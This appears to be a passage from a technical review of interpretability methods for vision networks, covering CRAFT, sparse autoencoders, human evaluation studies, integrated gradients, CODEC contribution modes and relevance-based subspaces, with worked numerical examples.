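Finally, CRAFT produces a heatmap for each concept, showing where in an image the concept occurs. Computing the heatmap requires the rate at which the amount of the concept changes with the pixels, but that amount is the solution to an optimisation problem and has no simple formula. Fel and colleagues obtain the rate of change by differentiating the conditions that any solution must satisfy.

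As a check, they ran the procedure on a ResNet with random weights. The resulting concepts mostly reflected colour, so the trained network's concepts depend on its training, not just the factorisation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A factorisation with 25 parts has far fewer parts than the layer has channels. Under superposition, a layer holds more features than channels, and a sparse autoencoder can look for them. It is a small separate network that takes in the activations $x$ at one position and tries to output them again. In the general form that Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give, it computes

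$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The list $z$ has one entry per learned feature, usually many more than there are channels. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction in the space of channels, and together the columns form the dictionary. The terms $b_{pre}$ and $b_{enc}$ are constants. In its standard version, training reduces the loss

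$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The squared error is lower when the reconstruction is more accurate. The penalty on the sum of the entries, called an L1 penalty, pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The layer with three features in two channels, in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, shows why the penalty helps. Rebuilding the activation $(0.6,0.8)$ exactly costs a penalty of $\lambda$ with the third feature alone and $1.4\lambda$ with the other two, so training favours the single feature. With $b_{pre}$ at zero, the following encoder finds it:

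$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac{3}{4}\\-\tfrac{4}{3}&1\\\tfrac{5}{2}&\tfrac{5}{2}\end{pmatrix}x + \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\-\tfrac{5}{2}\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

It turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1)$ into $(0,1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ into $(0,0,1)$. So three features come out of two channels.

The same encoder also makes mistakes. If an image contained the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, the encoder would output the feature $(0.6,0.8)$ instead. If that feature appears at half strength, as $(0.3,0.4)$, all three entries of the encoder's output are zero, so it misses the feature. The method assumes that features occur sparsely, and its results are reliable only to the extent that they do.

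### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five convolutional layers, which the Circuits researchers had studied unit by unit. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as there were channels in the part of the layer it described. Most positions in a photograph produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. Each autoencoder trained on about five billion activations.

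Gorton concentrated on the well-studied curve detectors of mixed3b. Some of the learned features closely match the ten known units, and others respond to curves in orientations that those units miss. Gorton checked this with the drawn-curve test from *Curve Detectors*, plotting response against orientation, and found that the new features filled several gaps. This is good evidence about what the features respond to, because it does not rely on anyone's impression of a few photographs.

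The autoencoder also split units that respond to several things into separate features. The Circuits researchers had been unable to classify unit 44 in the second layer. The autoencoder divided its activity among features for brightness gradients at various angles, contrasts between colours, and complex stripe patterns. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated a general boundary detector from one specific to fur. For these cases, Gorton relied on feature visualisations and on photographs that excite a feature at ten levels, from weak to maximal.

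The clearest case of splitting is unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. It divided mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double feature was an error and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the division depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

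Gorton presents these results as examples and does not claim to have measured how common such features are. The autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b covered only one of the parallel branches in each layer, on the assumption that a feature stays within a branch. When Gorton later trained on all the branches of mixed3b together, she found many features spread across several of them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80 per cent of their positive weight on the branch she had studied, so omitting the other branches affects the curve results less than it would affect a complete inventory of the layer.

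More recent work has applied sparse autoencoders to later layers of convolutional networks. *SALVE* (2025) used one on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, aiming to change the network's behaviour by editing the learned features. The autoencoder's input was the 512 numbers left after the network averages each channel over all positions. Averaging reduces the compute needed for training, but it discards location. In the small matrix above, averaging the positions $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,1,3)$ gives $(1,1,1.5)$, which is half of the last row. An autoencoder trained on averages therefore cannot distinguish two parts side by side from two parts in the same place. CRAFT also averages, but over small crops, so it loses less information about location.

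### Whether people can read the parts

A list of directions is little use unless people can work out what each one means. Several groups have tested whether volunteers or paid participants can do this, and their tasks measure different things.

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's decisions. They followed a protocol from an earlier benchmark and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's prediction and an explanation, then predicted its output on seven new images without explanations. The usefulness score is the average accuracy of participants who trained with explanations divided by that of participants who trained without them.

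The study used three scenarios. In the first, participants had to discover a bias in a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. In the second, the classifier sorted leaves, which is hard for non-experts. In the third, participants had to understand the complicated errors of a classifier that distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. Between 22 and 32 people saw CRAFT's explanations in each scenario.

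| Scenario | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with CRAFT | Usefulness: CRAFT | Usefulness: ACE | Usefulness: best heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 94.5% | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 86.1% | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 52.2% | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The gain is large for huskies and wolves, and most of it came from the concepts, since participants who saw them without the heatmaps scored 1.38. For leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap is too small to mean much with groups of this size. For foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none, and barely better than guessing. The method seems to help most when a classifier relies on a simple rule. Even then, people's success at predicting the classifier's decisions does not prove that the network uses the concepts. If grass accompanies whatever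 drives the decision, a concept for grass would also help people predict it.

Fel and colleagues ran two more tests to see whether sub-concepts are easier to recognise than the concepts they came from. The participants were 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. In one test, each person saw five crops and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly. Experts found it in 70.2 per cent of trials with concepts and 74.8 per cent with sub-concepts, a difference that chance could explain. Non-experts found it in 61.1 and 67.0 per cent, a difference that was just statistically significant. In the other test, people saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or with the larger concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. A smaller group of similar crops will look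 like a better match whether or not the network treats it as a unit, which weakens this result as evidence.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people can understand single channels, which shows how much room there is for parts that are easier to understand. For a unit chosen at random, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then picked which of two new photographs activates the unit more. More than 1,900 people took part, and the experiment covered 767 units in nine networks. Seven of the networks were convolutional, and two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another.

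When the example images were photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so someone who knew the answer in 60 per cent of trials and guessed in the rest would get the same score. Scores were lower for every network when the examples were feature visualisations, which fits the doubts Geirhos and colleagues raised about relying on such visualisations.

The 80 per cent figure also comes from an easy test, in which the two photographs were the ones in ImageNet that excited the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme pairs, taking the stronger photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, then the 95th and the 85th. Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. The distribution of activations had no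 separate peak for the strongest images, so the less extreme photographs probably did not excite the unit for some unrelated reason. People had learned what a unit's most extreme images look like, but this did little to help them predict its response to other images.

Larger networks were no easier to interpret. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional design with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. These results count against the hope that a larger network would have enough channels to give each feature its own. In most of the networks, a layer's depth was also a poor predictor of how interpretable its units were.

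Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit fires and how easy it is to understand. The penalty that makes a sparse autoencoder's features fire rarely may therefore not be enough to make them readable, although the study tested channels rather than learned directions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, directly compared single channels with features from dictionary methods, the family that includes non-negative factorisation and sparse autoencoders. An earlier version of the paper, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), describes three experiments with a pool of 560 participants. Bau and colleagues had shown that channels are easier to interpret than random directions, but in these experiments people found the dictionary features easier to interpret than channels. The advantage was largest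 in the deepest layers.

How a network is trained may matter more than its size for how readable its features are. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, trained sparse autoencoders on vision transformers and asked people to predict where a feature would activate in a new image. Features from networks trained on labelled images were consistently easier to predict than features from networks trained without labels or on very broad data. This may not hold for convolutional networks, but it suggests that the choice of network affects how readable a dictionary is.

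Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) replaces the participants with a program that does the same matching task using a measure of image similarity. The program's scores correlate highly with human ones, which makes it practical to score whole networks.

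Chiaburu and colleagues used language models to automate a different task, explaining what features respond to and testing those explanations. One program writes captions for small patches of an image. A language model reads the captions and a feature's activations in five images, and proposes what the feature responds to. A language model then uses that proposal to predict the feature's activation on patches of ten more images, five that excite the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. They checked this score with a user study, then compared it with the usual measures of a good dictionary, including reconstruction error, sparsity and how much the directions overlap. None of the measures correlated with the new score or with one another. They worked with transformers, but the warning also applies to the dictionary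 methods themselves, because a dictionary that rebuilds activations accurately from few features may still be hard for people to understand.

### Present in a layer but unused

A part that people can understand may have no effect on the prediction. Suppose the next layer weights the three channels of the small matrix by $(1,-2,0)$. The part $(2,1,0)$ then adds $2-2=0$, however strongly it is present, while $(0,1,3)$ adds $-2$. The factorisation does not show this difference because it does not use the next layer's weights. A dictionary may also omit a pattern with tiny activations, because the pattern hardly affects the reconstruction error, even though a later layer may multiply it by a large weight.

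Activations therefore show what is present in a layer, and researchers have to measure separately whether it matters for the output. They can account for the output from the start by factoring contributions, or they can measure importance afterwards, as CRAFT does with its Sobol indices. Fel and colleagues tested those indices on 100,000 ImageNet images. They removed concepts from the rebuilt activations in order of importance, then added them back in the same order, and recorded how fast the class score fell and rose. It changed faster in both tests with Sobol indices than with an older measure based on the score's rate of change. Sobol indices therefore rank CRAFT's concepts better, but they could do so even if the network itself divides its work differently.

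A convolutional network for recognising aircraft shows that a feature's presence can be a poor guide to its importance. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a small ConvNeXt to sort photographs into 70 aircraft families, with 92.2 per cent accuracy. The network's last stage outputs 768 channels at each position in a 7 by 7 grid. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variance in these activations. Some features responded mainly to recognisable details such as landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, but none of those Sharma examined closely responded to only one aircraft part.

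Sharma picked eight of these features by hand and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most. In one test, Sharma blurred the image around the patch, over an area of up to three by three positions. The score for the correct class fell by 4.5 on average, compared with 1.1 when the blur covered a random area of the same size. The blur changed the predicted class in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for random areas.

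The other test set the feature to zero inside the network without changing the image. Doing this at a single position lowered the score for the correct class by 0.007. The effect is small partly because the network's next step averages all 49 positions. But removing the feature from every position still lowered the score by only 0.098 and never changed the predicted class. Removing a random feature had almost no effect, so the selected features matter slightly.

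Sharma concludes that the evidence for an aircraft family is spread over many features and positions. This is plausible, since a biplane still has its propeller and tail when the network loses the feature for struts. The two tests also remove very different amounts of information. The blur covers up to nine of the 49 positions and affects every feature there, so the large drop shows that the region matters but is weak evidence about the one feature used to locate it. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features together to test whether they carry the evidence jointly.

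## Evidence from factoring contributions to the output

Sharma's aircraft features were easy to find in the activations, but removing them hardly changed the score. CODEC (contribution decomposition), which Melander and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, instead calculates how much each channel raised or lowered the output before looking for groups of channels.

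The simplest case is a linear read-out, in which the score is a weighted sum of the channels. Suppose three channels have activations $(4,2,1)$ and the score changes with them at rates of $(0.5,-1,3)$. Multiplying each pair gives the contributions:

$$(4\times 0.5,\;\; 2\times(-1),\;\; 1\times 3) = (2,-2,3)$$

The first channel is the most active, but the third raises the score the most, and the second lowers it. The three contributions add up to the score, which is 3.

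### Integrated gradients at a hidden layer

A real network is not linear between a hidden layer and the score, so the rate of change at the final image can be a poor measure of contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 by $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the rate of change is zero, so multiplying the input by the rate gives zero, although the input caused the whole rise. The product can also be far too large. If the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$ and $h$ is 1.1, the score is 0.1, but the product is 1.1.

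Integrated gradients avoid both errors by following the output from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input $x$. For images the baseline is usually a black picture. The contribution of input $i$ is its total change times the average rate along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the rate is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average rate, 0.5, by the change of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. The results always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it as a complete accounting of the change in the output.

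Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assign the whole rise of 1 to the first input, because it is smaller all along the path. Shapley values, which average over every order in which the inputs could switch to their final values, assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

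To apply the idea to hidden units, Melander and colleagues brighten the image from black in a straight line and let the hidden activations follow whatever curve results. The contribution of unit $j$ adds up its changes, each multiplied by the score's rate of change at that point:

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

They credit this formula to a 2019 study of retina models, but Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan had published it as conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that it amounts to integrated gradients along a path through the hidden layer.

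Another version treats the hidden layer as the input and moves its activations in a straight line. This can give different contributions from a path that starts from the image. For example, suppose a single input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the hidden units are $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, and the score is $h_1 h_2$. The straight line through the hidden layer gives each unit a contribution of $1/2$, while the path from the image gives $1/3$ to $h_1$ and $2/3$ to $h_2$. Both pairs add up to 1. Melander and colleagues prefer the path from the image because it also divides each unit's contribution among the pixels.

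At a hidden layer, completeness holds only if everything that reaches the score passes through that layer. If a skip connection carries part of the signal around the layer, the contributions leave that part out. The integral also has to be approximated, so the contributions add up to the score only roughly. Melander and colleagues used ten steps per image, while Sundararajan and colleagues mention 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. Even with ten steps, processing 50,000 images for the 16 blocks of a 50-layer ResNet took about four hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.3 hours for a simpler product of activation and a normalised rate of change.

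Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on InceptionV1. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell. The correlation between conductance and the fall was 0.79. When they repeated the test with activations as the measure, the correlation was 0.07. The product of activation and rate of change had the highest correlation, 0.92, but they point out that this test favours it, since switching off one filter is much like measuring a rate of change. When they removed filters cumulatively in order of conductance, the prediction changed after an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484.

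In another test, they used each measure to choose a few filters and trained a small classifier on them to tell five classes apart. Over four sets of classes, classifiers using ten filters reached 81.6 per cent accuracy when the filters were chosen by conductance, 76.0 per cent by the simple product and 48.5 per cent by activation. Most of the gain over activation therefore comes from taking the output into account, and the integral in conductance adds a smaller improvement.

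### One number for each channel

An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 class scores, so recording contributions to all of them would need a three-dimensional table of images, channels and classes. Melander and colleagues keep the table two-dimensional by measuring contributions to a single number per image, the target. Their standard target is the top logit, the highest raw class score. Their code can also use the sum of several top scores, or the entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes.

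How much a channel contributes depends on which output is chosen as the target. The supplement also uses the gap between the two highest scores as a target. A channel for fur might support "husky" and "wolf" equally, and would then contribute a lot to the top score but nothing to the gap. Contributions to the gap were about as sparse as contributions to the top score, and the autoencoder reconstructed them well in all four layers tested, but this doesn't show that it found the same groups for both targets.

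Each unit in a channel has its own contribution to the score. Because of completeness, the sum of these contributions can be read as the channel's net effect. But the sum can hide contributions that cancel. If a channel raises the score by 3 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another, its total is 0, the same as for a channel that did nothing.

Adding the positive and negative contributions separately would preserve the difference, giving $+3$ and $-3$. Melander and colleagues do this when they compare the two signs. But in their general description of the method, they add first and then split the total by sign, while in their account of the transformer experiments, they say they split first, as they did for convolutional networks. So it is unclear which order produced the groups they found in the ResNet. The channel in the example would enter the analysis with a value of 3 if they split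 first, but would drop out if they added first.

### From contributions to modes

The next step looks for channels whose contributions tend to occur together. Melander and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the table of contributions instead of on activations. It rebuilds the contributions $c$ of one image from a list of loadings $z$ and a dictionary $D$:

$$\hat{c} = Dz$$

Each column of the dictionary $D$ is a mode, which is a set of weights on the channels. A mode's loading measures how strongly it is present in an image. The dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels, and none of its entries can be negative. The encoder squeezes every loading into the range 0 to 1 and sets any below 0.9 to zero, so a mode is either absent from an image or present at nearly full strength. A small L1 penalty on the dictionary encourages modes with few channels.

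Before this step, they discard the negative contributions. In the example with contributions $(2,-2,3)$, the autoencoder receives $(2,0,3)$. The modes $(2,0,1)$ and $(0,0,2)$, each with a loading of 1, add up to this input exactly and split the third channel's contribution between them. The second channel's contribution is lost, although it lowered the score by as much as the first channel's raised it.

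Melander and colleagues leave negative contributions to future work, so their modes describe the evidence for the predicted class but not what lowered its score. This omission matters because a part can work mainly by suppression, as the mutually inhibiting chains in Olah and colleagues' dog-head circuit show.

The modes reconstruct the contributions well, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variance accounted for) of 0.85 across layers, compared with 0.84 when the same procedure is applied to activations. Differences between the two kinds of mode are therefore unlikely to be due to one autoencoder fitting its data much better than the other. A larger dictionary produced more modes that correlate with classes, but adding those modes together did not match the class any better, so the extra modes seem mostly redundant.

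### Changes with depth

Melander and colleagues computed the contributions in selected blocks of the ResNet for all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one is non-zero. At every depth, contributions were sparser than activations, so many channels that are active for an image contribute little to the prediction. Contributions also became sparser towards the output.

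They also averaged each channel's values within each class and counted the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to account for 95 per cent of the differences between classes. This number grew with depth for both activations and contributions, and was higher for contributions. So the network uses its channels in more varied combinations across classes than one would infer from the activations alone.

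In early blocks, a channel with large positive contributions tends to have large negative ones too. Melander and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that this correlation weakens with depth, so that late channels lean more towards either raising or lowering the score. They suggest that neighbouring edges and textures carry much the same information, and that early channels both add and subtract to remove this redundancy. They compare this to retinal cells that respond to light in the centre of their receptive field and are inhibited by light around it.

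Summing a channel's contributions into a single number loses the most information in early blocks, where large positive and negative contributions cancel. There is less cancelling in late blocks, but discarding negative contributions there may remove nearly all of some channels' effect on the output.

### The predicted class inside the contributions

To interpret the modes, Melander and colleagues correlated each mode's loadings with class membership. Contribution modes matched classes better than single channels did, and better than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network. They counted a match when the correlation exceeded 0.2, which is a low bar. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a mode that fires for all 50 images of a class and for 1,200 others has a correlation of about 0.2 with that class. Such a mode is not a detector for one class, though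 it might represent something that many classes share.

Melander and colleagues stress that the autoencoder was never given class labels. But the contributions depend on the network's own prediction, because they are calculated for the score of the predicted class. As a result, two nearly identical activations can produce entirely different contributions. For example, let the score for class A be 5 times the second channel, and the score for class B be 5 times the first. One image has activations $(1.0, 1.1)$ and another has $(1.1, 1.0)$. The network assigns the first to A and the second to B, and their contributions to the winning scores are $(0, 5.5)$ and $(5.5, 0)$.

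A good classifier's predicted class usually matches the true class, so some of the higher class correlation may come from the choice of target rather than from what the layer computes. This argument rests on how the target is defined, and Melander and colleagues do not test it. A fairer comparison would use a target that treats all classes alike, such as the entropy. They offer that target and use it to check how sparse contributions are, but they report class correlations for the top logit.

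A more recent method provides evidence that contributions do carry the predicted class. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, a preprint from September, analyse the last layer, where many convolutional networks average each channel over all positions and then compute every class score as a weighted sum. They want to avoid counting the same evidence twice when channels are correlated. For each channel, a program takes a set of sample images and does the following:

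1. It removes from the class score whatever the other channels can predict.
2. It removes from the channel whatever the other channels can predict.
3. It fits the remainder of the score to the remainder of the channel, which gives the channel's coefficient.

In geometry, this is called an oblique projection. It helps more with tabular data, where several non-linear layers lie between a feature and the last layer. Caicedo and colleagues tested it on an artificial function with known components, which it recovered with a score of 0.989, compared with 0.922 for integrated gradients. It should change very little for the channels of a convolutional network. The class score is already an exact weighted sum of the averaged channels, so by a standard result in regression, the procedure returns the original weights unless some channel is an exact combination of the others. For example, if the score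 is $0.5h_1 - h_2 + 3h_3$, the first channel's coefficient is 0.5 however closely the channels are correlated. The contribution is then the activation times the weight, apart from small technical adjustments.

The heatmaps fit this expectation. Caicedo and colleagues compared theirs with those from GradCAM, a common method that weights each channel's map by how fast the class score changes with it. They masked the most highlighted regions step by step and measured how fast the probability of the class fell. Their method did slightly worse over 24 combinations of network and data set, by 0.011 when both scored about 0.6.

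In a more relevant test, Caicedo and colleagues used contributions to find similar images with an 18-layer ResNet trained on 200 classes. For each new image, they listed every channel's contribution to the predicted class and found the eight training images with the most similar lists. On average, 71.3 per cent of these neighbours had a matching class, compared with 65.4 per cent when they searched by activations. But the network classified one picture of a picket fence as a space heater, and the four nearest images by contributions were all space heaters. The nearest images by activations included two picket fences. They explain that searching by contributions to the wrong class finds neighbours from that class. This supports the concern about CODEC's class correlations, although the evidence comes from a different network and only from the last layer.

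### Switching modes off and keeping only modes

Interventions are a better test because they measure what the network itself does. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode with the highest correlation and ranked the channels by their weight in it. They then removed either the top channels or all the others, and measured accuracy on that class and on another class picked at random. They repeated this with activation modes.

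The main example is the black widow spider. Ablating 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best match the class, greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows and left its accuracy on other classes almost unchanged. Keeping only those channels left a network that recognised black widows but not other classes. Across classes, abolishing recognition of the target meant ablating fewer channels when they were chosen using contribution modes rather than activation modes. Ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks, which may mean that the network begins to represent the image's meaning differently there.

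The method also works for broader categories. Melander and colleagues summed all modes whose correlation with "any breed of dog" exceeded 0.2. Removing the combined mode's channels in blocks 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs but had little effect on other classes.

The ablation results are good evidence that the selected channels are necessary for their class. The preservation results are weaker evidence, because a network that labelled every picture "black widow" would also be right on all black widows and wrong on everything else. Selecting channels by their contributions to the black widow score tends to find those that raise it, so keeping only those channels could produce this bias. Reporting how often the reduced network mistakes other animals for black widows would show whether it does.

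The comparison also does not show how much the modes add. Contribution modes have an advantage over activation modes because they include information about the output. But one could use that information without an autoencoder, by averaging each channel's contribution over all images of a class and picking the channels with the highest averages. In one block, the mode that best matches "panda" has a correlation of 0.6 with this average, so the two overlap but are not the same. Melander and colleagues do not report an ablation based on these averages. Their results therefore support using contributions to choose channels more strongly than they support the claim that modes are the network's own working parts.

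### From modes back to pixels

The last step of CODEC shows what in the image acts through a mode. It follows the rates of change from the score back to the pixels, but only through the mode's main channels. For pixel $i$ and mode $m$, the value on the map is

$$C_i^{(m)} = x_i \sum_{j\in m} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

where the sum covers all positions in those channels. In the first example, the third channel had an activation of 1 and a contribution of 3. Suppose the activation comes from two pixels as $h_3 = 0.5x_1 + 0.25x_2$, with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$. Then each pixel receives $3\times0.5\times1 = 1.5$ and $3\times0.25\times2 = 1.5$, which add up to the channel's contribution.

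Melander and colleagues map two modes from the seventh block, both correlated with the class "violin", onto four photographs from different classes. Each mode highlights the same kind of recognisable thing in every photograph, such as shiny wood or hands. Unlike an ordinary heatmap, the modes can therefore separate the wood from the hands. They do not show whether the network needs both together, because contributions are always added together, even for a score like $h_1 h_2$ that is zero unless both units are active.

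The maps are also less exact than the method that finds the modes. To save computing time, Melander and colleagues use the rates of change at the final image without integrating, so the values on a map may not add up to the mode's integrated contribution. They also keep only the positive values, smooth the map and strengthen its contrast. Exact maps are possible under the theory but take more computing time. Nobody has tested whether people can use these maps to predict what the network will do, as Fel and colleagues did for CRAFT.

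### Vision transformers

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to models of the retina and to ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. For the transformer, they treated the image patches as positions and each entry in a patch's list of numbers as a channel. They analysed the output of each block, of its attention layer, which mixes information between patches, and of its MLP, a small network that processes each patch separately.

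Ablation was less effective in the transformer than in the ResNet, and least effective for the layers inside the blocks, partly because skip connections carry the signal around these layers and so their contributions are incomplete. Removing a whole MLP or attention layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10 per cent. Melander and colleagues add that nothing in a transformer's architecture makes it use a channel the same way at every position, so summing over patches may be the wrong way to summarise a channel's contribution.

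In the transformer, activation modes correlated more strongly with classes than contribution modes did, but removing contribution modes caused damage more specific to the target class. In the deeper half of the network, removing activation modes from the block outputs hurt other classes more than the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that in those layers, the channels most active for a class may act against it.

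So a mode's correlation with a class is a poor guide to its effect on that class, and the class correlations in the ResNet are weaker evidence than the ablations. The result also limits the objection about the choice of target. The transformer analysis also used the predicted class in its target, but its contribution modes were still less correlated with classes than its activation modes, so using the predicted class doesn't guarantee a higher correlation.

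### Relevance-based subspaces

Before CODEC, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) had also divided a layer into parts by their effect on the output. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, they looked for directions in the space of channels instead of groups of channels. They mostly measured effect with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's amount among the units that feed into it.

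Let $a$ be the activations at one position and $c$ the relevance of each channel divided by its activation. This second list, the context vector, plays the part of the rates of change. Chormai and colleagues choose sets of directions at right angles to one another. If the columns of $U_k$ are the directions in subspace $k$, its relevance is

$$R_k = (U_k^{T}a)^{T}(U_k^{T}c)$$

With $a=(4,2,1)$ and $c=(0.5,-1,3)$, the three channels have relevances of 2, $-2$ and 3, which add up to 3. If we replace the first two channels with the directions $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, their relevances are $-1.5$ and $1.5$, and the total is still 3. Every set of perpendicular directions that spans the layer gives the same total, so we cannot use completeness to tell which directions are the right parts.

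The choice requires another criterion. One of their methods, principal relevant component analysis, finds the directions with the highest average relevance over many images. These are the leading eigenvectors of the average of $ac^{T}+ca^{T}$. This matrix measures how strongly activity in one channel coincides with the output's sensitivity to another. If $c$ equals $a$, the method becomes ordinary principal component analysis, which finds directions of large activity whether or not the output depends on them.

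The other method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides the whole layer into several subspaces. It favours subspaces that have very high relevance for some images, and penalises a division that leaves one subspace with little relevance overall. Like CODEC, it uses only positive relevance to choose its parts, but it analyses each position separately, so effects at different positions cannot cancel, and it usually works on one class at a time. For the class "basketball", four subspaces in VGG-16 seemed to respond to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

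To test whether the subspaces highlight different evidence, Chormai and colleagues made a heatmap for each one. Step by step, they removed the image patches that the four heatmaps marked as most relevant and measured how quickly the class score fell. A lower number in the table means a faster fall. The third row uses the same procedure with the activations in place of the context vector, so it does not take the output into account.

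| Division of the layer | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one heatmap) | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Four subspaces from activations | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| Four subspaces from relevance | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Random subspaces do better than a single heatmap, so part of the improvement does not depend on finding the right division. The last two rows show the effect of using the output, the same comparison Melander and colleagues make between contributions and activations. Relevance gives a clear improvement in VGG-16. It gives none in NFNet-F0, the most accurate of the ImageNet networks tested, and in the ResNet the difference is smaller than the reported error of up to 0.40. Using the output therefore helps in some networks and layers, but activations alone can sometimes give an equally good division.

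Chormai and colleagues also tested their method on a known flaw in VGG-16, which uses watermarks of Chinese characters as evidence for the class "carton" because many training pictures of cartons have them. One of four subspaces highlighted the watermarks, and its relevance separated pictures with watermarks from those without at an AUROC of 0.909 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). An older method that clusters whole heatmaps reached 0.842.

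They then added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures from four similar classes, such as crates and envelopes. Accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. When they subtracted the subspace's unusually high relevance from the "carton" score, accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures raised it by 4.8 points, but requires someone to know about the flaw and make such pictures. The improvement from the correction shows that the subspace's relevance is a usable estimate of how much the watermark added to the score. But the correction changes only the final score and leaves the subspace active inside the network, so it does not test how the later layers would behave without the subspace.

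## Evidence from removing connections

Chormai and colleagues corrected the "carton" score without changing anything inside the network. A more direct test is to delete connections and measure what the network can still compute. If the network still computes a feature after losing nearly all the connections that lead to it, the few that remain may be the mechanism that produces it.

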